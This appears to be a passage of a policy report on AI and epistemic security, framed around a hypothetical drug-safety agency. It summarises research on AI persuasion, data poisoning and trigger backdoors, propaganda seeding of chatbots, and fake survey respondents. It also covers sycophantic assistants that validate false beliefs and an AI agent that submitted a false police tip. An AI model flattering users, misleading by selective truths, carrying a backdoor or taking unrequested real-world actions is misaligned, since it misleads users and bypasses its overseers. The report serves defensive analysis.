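Conversations with AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied why talking to AI makes people less confident in conspiracy theories they believe. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they removed possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message that addressed the participant's own reasons. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

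People who believe conspiracy theories often respond to evidence that addresses their particular reasons for believing. Few human debunkers know enough about every theory to supply that evidence. The drug-safety agency could use the method openly, for example to answer patients who have heard that a vaccine contains poison.

What looks like evidence can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI system argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects. On average, arguing against the theories was no more persuasive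 than arguing for them, although it more often produced very large changes of mind.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information substantially reduced its ability to raise belief, to 4.6 points, but it could still lower belief by 11 points. The remaining increase came largely from paltering, which means selecting or arranging true statements to suggest something false. The campaign that urged doctors to report liver damage from one drug but not another worked similarly, since every report was true but the overall picture was wrong. Checking claims one by one would miss the problem in both cases.

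Three of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, mostly followed instructions to promote the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but an attacker will choose one that complies.

Costello and colleagues also found that after a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its earlier false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. This is a good reason to correct falsehoods quickly. But the researchers knew exactly who had heard which false claims, while an agency fighting a covert campaign usually wouldn't know who had heard false claims or what those claims were.

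### Poisoning what a model learns

An attacker can also corrupt the sources an AI system draws on instead of targeting people directly. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Poisoning means planting material there, or in another source the system uses, to change its output.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that it takes about as many documents to poison a large model as a small one. It had been natural to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch and planted documents that taught them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every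 size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up just 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. A hundred documents were not enough at any size.

Researchers call this kind of hidden response to a trigger a backdoor. It is hard to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A backdoor in the agency's system might make it summarize every drug correctly except one, whose brand name is the trigger. Testing the system on a thousand other drugs would not reveal the backdoor.

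The experiment does not show that an attacker could do this to a commercial system. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe. In a related test, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They also leave open whether more complicated behavior would take more documents.

Planting a false belief may be harder than planting a backdoor, because thousands of accurate pages in the training data contradict a false claim about a common painkiller, while nothing contradicts what the model is taught about an obscure trigger phrase. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to worry about hidden triggers than about 250 web pages teaching a model that aspirin is deadly.

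If a system also retrieves outside sources, an attacker can influence its answers without tampering with its training. A forged article can affect an answer the day a search engine finds it. The effect ends when somebody removes the article, unless the system has stored what it read.

### The Pravda network and gaps in coverage

The best-known suspected case is a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that an earlier American Sunlight Project report had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. The project called this "LLM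 grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

In March 2025, the misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5 percent of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site.

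Nearly all those citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which little reliable information exists. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only a Pravda article. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

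Later audits seem to disagree sharply. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers two models' answers on topics where GDI had found a data void. Most recently, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a larger automated audit, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December.

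| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Chatbots repeated them in about a third of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | A mixture of well-known and very obscure false claims | 5 percent of answers supported them |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | About one in six answers supported or amplified them, and 52 percent rebutted them |
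| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70 percent of answers repeated contested or false claims |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and general questions about Ukraine | Much less repetition than earlier work suggested, and least on general questions |

Much of the disagreement between audits may come from their choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 70 percent of its answers about neglected topics and 2 percent of its other answers. An audit that splits its questions equally between the two will find a rate of 36 percent. If only one real user in a thousand asks about a neglected topic, the rate in everyday use will be about 2.1 percent. The audits also count different things, since a chatbot can repeat a claim in order to question it. Greene and Shapiro found that more than half the time when models gave the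 Kremlin's perspective, they did so to question it.

Attackers can also combine data voids with deliberate planting. Lawfare distinguishes between AI failures that follow from stories already circulating widely on fringe sites and failures that somebody set out to cause. But an attacker can look for a void and fill it, or create one by inventing an event that no honest outlet has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues show that chatbots are seldom wrong about Ukraine in general, though it may still be easy to mislead one about a single obscure subject.

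The agency often works on obscure subjects. A new drug for a rare disease may have only two published studies, so three forged ones would outnumber them, whereas three more articles about aspirin would make no difference. The agency's system should therefore report how many independent sources it found, as well as what they concluded.

An auditor can investigate the source of a chatbot's false claim by repeating the question with the search function turned off. If the claim disappears, the chatbot probably found it by searching. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training. The distinction matters because blocking a site does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

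Some developers filter such material out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. GDI similarly proposes a regularly updated list of sites for chatbots to avoid. But lists miss new sites and copies elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes X users attach to misleading posts. A system that relies on Wikipedia could take in a planted claim without using a banned site, unless it traces the claim to its original source.

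### Corrupting what institutions measure

Fabricated evidence can lead an institution to a false conclusion even if nobody persuades its staff of anything and its AI system works perfectly. Surveys are an easy target because researchers now recruit many respondents online and never meet them. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people.

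A few fake answers can change the result of a close poll. If 510 people in a poll of 1,000 prefer one candidate and 490 the other, 21 fake respondents can reverse the lead. Estimates of rare events are even easier to distort. Suppose an agency surveys 2,000 patients who take a drug, and 20 of them report jaundice, a yellowing of the skin that can be a sign of liver damage. Forty fake respondents who all report jaundice would raise the rate from 1 percent to 2.9 percent. The agency would probably open an investigation, although 98 percent of its respondents were real.

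Screening helps, but forgers can adapt to it. Costello and colleagues began their surveys with a test to keep out bots, then had a language model flag written answers that seemed to come from AI. Starting from a list of real people is a more lasting defense. The agency could invite patients from prescription records and give each a single-use code. This would stop anyone from inventing forty patients, though a real patient could still have a chatbot write her answers.

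The persuasion experiments also depend on online participants. If many had been bots or had answered carelessly, the measured changes of opinion would mean little. The long-term follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is some evidence against this, because careless participants would be unlikely to give answers that still reflected the conversation months later.

Institutions also judge public opinion, and sometimes drug safety, by what people write online. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn of groups of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities, coordinate and adapt to the responses they get. The paper makes proposals but doesn't measure how well such swarms work. Parts of the technique already exist, though. According to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations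 now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public.

Older fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted the same text. AI can give each persona its own history and style. Three hundred personas could join a forum for patients, spend months discussing recipes and side effects, and then start mentioning liver pain in different words and on different days. If an agency monitoring the forum treated them as independent, their agreement would look like overwhelming evidence, even though one person controlled them all.

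Verifying everyone's identity would make this much harder, but it would also drive away patients with conditions they want to keep private. The agency could instead treat forum posts as grounds for starting an inquiry but not for issuing a warning.

Forgers can also invent entire studies, even without AI. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a paper linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates among COVID-19 patients. The paper drew on records of about 96,000 patients that the company Surgisphere said it had collected from hospitals around the world. Within days, the World Health Organization paused part of an international trial of the drug. The journal retracted the paper within two weeks of publication, after Surgisphere declined to give independent reviewers the full data.

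AI makes it easier to fabricate the data for a scientific paper. In 2023, three researchers in Italy, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare, used GPT-4 to invent patient data showing that one cornea operation was better than another. Experts who examined the data for *Nature* noticed that some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, and that eyesight after surgery bore no relation to eyesight before it. Checks like these will catch careless forgers, but a forger who runs them first can fix the data before submitting it. Forgers would find it much harder to pass an inspection at the hospital, where an inspector can compare a sample of the records with the patients' original files.

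### Are these fears overstated?

Several researchers think people are too alarmed about misinformation. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. Simon and Altay made a similar argument about elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, and Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than many suppose.

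The evidence on reach gives this view considerable support. A false article has no effect on people who never read it, and few people discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. People who discuss politics with them tend to be the most interested in it, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

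People are also careful about what they pass on. Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to an AI. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who were likely to post in its favor fell by about 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with any model, even though private belief often rose a lot. The posts were imaginary, but the result suggests that a false belief may spread less readily than a correction.

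Alyukov and colleagues point out that Russian campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and that panic about disinformation can itself make people distrust reliable news and support repressive policies.

The claim that people are hard to fool is weaker when they cannot independently check what they are told. In these experiments, people could not tell accurate claims from false ones during a conversation, and on average AI persuaded them of falsehoods about as well as truths. Small effects can also matter. If a tenth of ten million voters used a chatbot that covertly shifted their support by 1 percentage point, about 10,000 votes would change. That would decide only a very close election, and the true effect might be zero, but a chatbot could reach those million people for eight weeks, which no single advertisement or canvasser does.

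The skeptics' case is also mostly about the general public, where it is fairly strong, at least while people seldom discuss politics with chatbots. It is much weaker when an attacker needs to mislead only five assessors, or an AI system searching a topic that hardly anyone has written about. It does not apply to a forged dataset, which can mislead even people who reason perfectly.

### Rules on manipulation

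Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would fairly clearly cover a chatbot that tricked patients into stopping a medicine they needed. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot that covertly moved opinion about basic income by a percentage point, because somebody would have to show a change in behavior and a significant harm.

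The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers can sign it to help show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. For the most capable models, signatories must assess and reduce four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, including the distortion of beliefs as well as behavior. The code focuses on manipulation aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, who could include the agency's assessors.

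AI companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion differently. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it from the dangerous capabilities its framework tracks. The company chose instead to restrict the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigate misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

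Any such threshold depends on what the developer measures. A test in which paid participants discuss a set topic measures how persuasive a model can be, but it may greatly overstate the model's effect on ordinary users. Velez and colleagues recommend that developers also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in everyday use. The paid test's result may be more relevant to the agency's assessors, because they consult their system about every drug they review.

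## Damage to knowledge without an attacker

Assessors who consult an AI system about every drug may lose the ability to judge its answers, even if nobody tries to deceive them. They can get out of practice, or come to rely on a system whose answers match what they already think. If other agencies use the same system, they will all tend to make the same mistakes. What the system writes can also resurface later and be mistaken for new evidence.

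### Skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers in the three months before they introduced such software and the three months after, when they used it only on some days. On the days without it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

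On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that it had raised detection by about 3 points, although both rates were lower than the original 28.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. Either way, an agency should measure how well its assessors work alone before it introduces an AI system, so that it can compare later results with that baseline.

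The Polish study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centers carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably still affected the result after statistical adjustment. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

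A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
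| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, neither group did detectably better or worse after using AI than before. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial does not refute the Polish result, but it makes a large and lasting loss of skill less likely. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on but didn't measurably learn from it. An agency could similarly mistake a new assessor's good results with an AI system for growing competence.

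Three randomized trials of AI tutors measured learning more directly, and their results conflict. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. According to Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), this raised test scores by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested practice software with an AI tutor on struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about as much as the same software seems to achieve without AI. In a comparison of sections of the same course at a US university, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* that access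 to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The Tennessee students seldom used the tutor. The median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In Sierra Leone, students worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had designed. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of Gemini, the pair work and the lesson design. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside organization wrote and administered the tests.

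Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse when they later took exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. Whether AI helps or harms learning may depend on whether it makes people do the work themselves. The three trials of 2026 can't confirm this, because they also differed in country, age group and how they measured success.

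Some lost skills don't matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can't navigate by the stars anymore because they have GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, or to judge and act according to their own values. The agency's staff can safely forget how to type up paper forms, but some of them still need to be able to read a patient's report and notice when the summary has left something out.

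### An agency that stops reading the reports

Suppose the assessors stop reading the original reports because the system's summaries are nearly always right. The system misses 5 of every 100 dangerous drugs. When the assessors read the reports, they caught 3 of those 5, so the agency missed 2. Now they are out of practice and catch only 1, so the agency misses 4. Testing the system alone would not reveal this decline, because the system is as accurate as before.

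Experts tend to accept AI systems' mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another experiment, a model's bad advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy, so a training course is unlikely to be enough to prevent such errors. Most of these studies were small or had weak designs, and Sánchez concludes that they do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

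A good system also gives people little practice at catching its mistakes. If it misleads an assessor about one drug in 200 and she reviews 100 drugs a year, she will come across an error about once every two years. Weapons in luggage are also rare, so airports insert fictitious ones into some X-ray images to give screeners regular practice. The agency could plant errors in some summaries, record how many the assessors catch, and tell them about the errors before they make a decision.

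It could also have assessors judge a random share of drugs from the original reports before they see the system's answer. Sánchez recommends a similar practice for doctors, called "calibrated reliance", in which the doctor forms a hypothesis first, treats the AI's answer as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. Nobody has yet tested whether working this way improves outcomes for patients, and it would take up some of the time the system was meant to save the agency.

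### Systems that agree too readily

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. This can make a system sycophantic, meaning it puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for the effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated how likely the rest were to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. On a four-level scale, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time.

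About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. In some of the severe cases, Claude told users who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and under 1 percent of those about software.

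AI assistants most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought. False precision about things nobody could know was the next most common problem, and fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, so these conversations tended to escalate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to others, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

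These figures mostly describe what a conversation could do to someone's beliefs. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100. This is probably an underestimate, since people who are deceived rarely say so. But many of these users already held the belief before the conversation, and an observational study can't show what they would have thought without Claude.

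Experiments can separate the two. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots across three experiments. A short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them made their views more extreme and more certain, while one with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and considered it unbiased, but they thought the one that challenged them was highly biased. The enjoyment came from being validated, whereas the change in attitudes came from a one-sided selection of facts. Telling a chatbot to stop complimenting users would therefore not fix the more serious problem of one-sided facts.

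An assessor might ask an AI system, "This looks like alcohol damage to me. Do the reports support that?" Suppose she is 60 percent sure. If the system agrees 95 percent of the time when she is right and 20 percent of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to 88 percent. If it instead agrees 85 percent of the time when she is wrong, her confidence should rise only to 63 percent. The system's answer could look the same in both cases. She can get a more useful answer by asking what the reports suggest without giving her own opinion. A colleague could also put the opposite view to the system in a separate session, and if it agrees with both of them, its agreement is weak evidence.

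### The same mistake everywhere

A system that never flatters anyone can still harm collective knowledge if everybody relies on it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, warns of "monocultures" in which most people use AI agents trained on overlapping data and toward similar goals. People would then gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in the same few ways. Highly efficient searches might also take away the discoveries people make while looking for something else. The paper presents arguments for these concerns but doesn't measure the risks.

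*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence that models share errors. It examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built the models. Using a second model to check the first therefore catches fewer errors than the second model's accuracy suggests.

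Suppose five countries' agencies each miss 10 percent of dangerous drugs, independently of one another. All five will miss the same drug about once in 100,000 cases. If they all adopt one system that misses only 5 percent, and follow its advice, each agency halves its own error rate. But whenever the system misses a drug, all five miss it, so the chance that nobody notices the danger rises to 1 in 20. Correcting a shared system once corrects it everywhere, but somebody has to find the error first, and disagreement between independent agencies would often have revealed it.

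The agencies could share a system for routine work but deliberately keep some differences. One could go on collecting complete hospital records, for example, while another has assessors read a sample of reports without AI. Each would give up some efficiency to benefit the others, so they would probably need a formal agreement.

### AI output that returns as evidence

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The submission was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, published by Fortune the same month, reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

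Anthropic described the impact of these actions as minimal, and a single tip caught by a spam filter is poor evidence that AI is corrupting public records. The delay is more worrying, because for two months the police had a false statement on file and no warning from the company whose model had written it. An AI agent testing a drug-safety agency's public form could submit an invented patient in the same way. If the report were plausible enough to get past a spam filter, the agency might count it as a real case.

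More often, people will add AI-written text to the public record themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that about 9 percent of recent US news articles are at least partly AI-written. It also describes how an agent preparing a report on market sentiment might pick up a fictional story that a company is about to collapse. Other systems would repeat the report, and each repetition would look like another source. This is also semantic laundering, but through the public record instead of a tool.

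In drug safety, a feedback loop could start even if every statement is true. Suppose 100 patients report liver pain and the agency mentions a possible problem on its website. Chatbots tell other patients who ask about the drug, and some of them report pain they would otherwise have ignored. If each report leads to 0.3 further reports on average, the total will be 100 / (1 − 0.3), or about 143. If each leads to 0.9, the total will be 1,000. Some of the extra reports may describe real injuries, so the agency shouldn't discard them. But it should ask people what prompted them to report, and not treat reports that followed its announcement as independent confirmation of the problem.

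Training models on the output of earlier models can also create a loop. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues, found that successive models trained this way lost rare cases first. That would be particularly bad for drug safety, which depends on noticing rare injuries. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that models avoid the collapse if developers keep the original data and add new output to it, so the danger lies mainly in replacing human records. An agency would run that risk if it replaced its original reports with the system's summaries.

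In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use a formal model to show how good advice could also stop people from adding to shared knowledge. In the model, someone who works on a problem learns about her own case and adds a little to what everyone knows. When AI advises her on her case, she puts in less effort and contributes less. If the advice is accurate enough, and people cut back their effort readily enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears even though everyone still gets good advice. For example, an assessor who reads a hundred reports might notice an unexpected pattern and tell her colleagues, but she won't if she reads only the system's verdicts.

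The model's key assumption is that general knowledge comes from human effort and that AI does not replace this contribution. That assumption looked safer a few years ago, before AI systems were proving new theorems and finding errors in physicists' calculations. If AI adds more to shared knowledge than is lost as people contribute less, the stock can grow. But the agency's knowledge depends on someone examining patients, so the model's warning applies more directly to it, at least until AI systems can arrange examinations themselves.

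### AI agents that pursue and shape knowledge

These risks would grow if AI systems began to investigate questions on their own. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* defines an epistemic AI agent as one that works without sustained human input toward goals such as finding the truth, and that changes what people and other systems can know. Such agents might design experiments, report the news, teach, or decide how to organize an archive. An agent can meet this definition whether or not it has beliefs. For example, an agent that reorganized the drug-safety database could make old reports of liver damage practically impossible to find, even if it had no beliefs about them.

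Several of the paper's proposals would make the origin of information easier to trace. Each agent would carry a credential, which could name its owner, model version and main training data. When one agent asked another for information, both would log the exact question, the answer and the sources behind it. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs. This would help the agency find reports that came from an AI agent, provided the agent's developer had adopted the system. According to the paper, the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out, and it could also aid surveillance.

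Another proposal is for "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected datasets of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and similar bodies would maintain them as a reference. A sanctuary for drug safety could hold thousands of cases that doctors have confirmed by examining the patients. The agency could test new AI systems against these cases and notice if the systems' answers drifted over time. The dataset wouldn't give assessors practice at making their own judgments, so the agency would also need to protect time for them to work without AI.

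To protect human reasoning, the paper recommends that AI agents support people's thinking instead of replacing it. An agent might ask a user what she thinks of how her notes are structured before offering to turn them into an essay. This resembles the tutors that gave hints and has a similar weakness, since users may find the questions annoying and switch to a system that just answers. The paper suggests letting people choose between different kinds of systems, which would help those who want to be challenged but do little for those who prefer flattery. An employer has more control and can require its assessors to write down a view first.

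### What AI does for knowledge

But there is also strong evidence that AI helps people find things they would otherwise miss. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, so finding more cancers did not mean missing others. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 colonoscopy trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent, though her own hospital found no improvement when it tried such software.

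The evidence for these benefits is considerably better than the evidence for lost skill. Even if doctors get somewhat worse at working alone, patients can be better off overall as long as the software is available and the doctors catch enough of its mistakes.

But people don't automatically benefit from a system that outperforms them. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors must often have failed to get the right answer from the model or to recognize it when they did. Agency staff who were too skeptical could waste good advice in the same way, so an agency should measure how often its assessors wrongly follow the system and how often they wrongly overrule it.

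AI forecasting has improved quickly. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots in a separate comparison. The professionals had been well ahead about a year earlier. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, so the agency could have its system predict which new drugs will need warnings within two years, then score the predictions.

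AI can also give people access to expertise they could never afford. The schools in Sierra Leone used it where qualified teachers are scarce. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that an agent could help a patient in a consultation by explaining jargon, checking the doctor's advice for conflicts of interest and proposing questions to ask. Patients who understood their medicines better might also send the agency better reports.

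Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that good and bad reasoning can both be self-reinforcing, because people who reason badly struggle to tell which methods would help them improve. It recommends establishing good methods before anyone knows which side they will favor. For example, drug manufacturers might accept a fair test of AI risk assessments today but oppose it once the AI has criticized their products. The essay also proposes testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related matters with an AI. Such a test would detect both flattery and one-sided evidence, even if everything the AI wrote was true.

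### Security, safety or maintenance?

People usually call protection against accidents safety and protection against deliberate harm security. By that division, an assessor forgetting how to read a report is a safety problem, or just a maintenance problem, like rust on a bridge. Accidental damage doesn't adapt to inspections. An agency can therefore find ordinary errors by checking a fixed selection of reports each month, but an attacker who learned the selection would put forged reports outside it.

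The two also call for different treatment of staff. In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the industry learns a lot from these reports. Security investigations look for a culprit, which gives people a reason to keep quiet. Assessors who feared such an investigation might not admit that they had approved twenty summaries without reading the originals, and their managers would not find out how common this had become.

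Epistemic security should still cover decay to some extent. An agency that can no longer check its evidence has lost part of what epistemic security is meant to protect, whatever the cause. Often the agency also can't identify the cause at first. When the police received the false tip, for example, they could not have told from the tip alone whether it came from a prankster, a criminal or a misdirected AI agent.

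Neglected skills also make attacks easier. Suppose a forger adds 20 fake reports to an agency's database, and the agency's assessors read a random 5 percent of all reports. If they recognize every fake they read, they have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance falls to 40 percent if they recognize half of the fakes they read, and to about 10 percent if they recognize one in ten. This happens even though the agency still reads as many reports as its rules require.

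The agency should therefore treat its assessors' ability to work unaided as part of its defenses, but look after it as a matter of safety and maintenance. It should test that ability regularly, encourage people to admit lapses, and fix the workload or software that caused them before looking for someone to blame. It should bring in its security staff when errors cluster around one company's drug or keep appearing just outside the sample that assessors read, because accidents seldom follow such a pattern for long.

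## Treating knowledge representability as a security goal

Even well-practiced assessors cannot check an AI system's findings if nobody can put them into words. A drug-safety agency could therefore treat knowledge representability as something to protect in advance, much as it protects patients' records from tampering. Whether it should depends on what it would require and what it would have to give up.

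### A requirement for the agency

The agency's rule might look like this:

| Question | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| What must stay readable? | Any finding that could lead the agency to issue, refuse or withdraw a warning, along with the reports and studies behind it |
| To whom? | An assessor who did not build the system and has two working days, and an outside specialist who has a month |
| Against what pressures? | Updates to the model, a change of supplier, the loss of experienced staff, and attempts by manufacturers or insiders to hide a finding |
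| How does the agency test this? | With an exercise every three months |
| What if a finding fails? | It can start an inquiry but cannot justify withdrawing a warning |

The rule covers claims and their grounds, not every calculation inside the model. It also covers decisions not to warn, which are harder to check because an all-clear contains no pattern to examine. The agency could require the system to list the harms it looked for and estimate how large a harm it might have missed. One example from CIOMS is software that helps dismiss false alarms using a type of decision tree, a series of simple questions about each case. An assessor can follow the questions and see why the software dismissed a signal.

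The exercise would have two parts. In the first, assessors would receive 20 pairs of findings and pick the genuine finding in each pair. The other would be a copy into which a colleague has put an error, such as a withdrawn report or the wrong group of patients. Someone who guessed would get about 10 right and have a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more.

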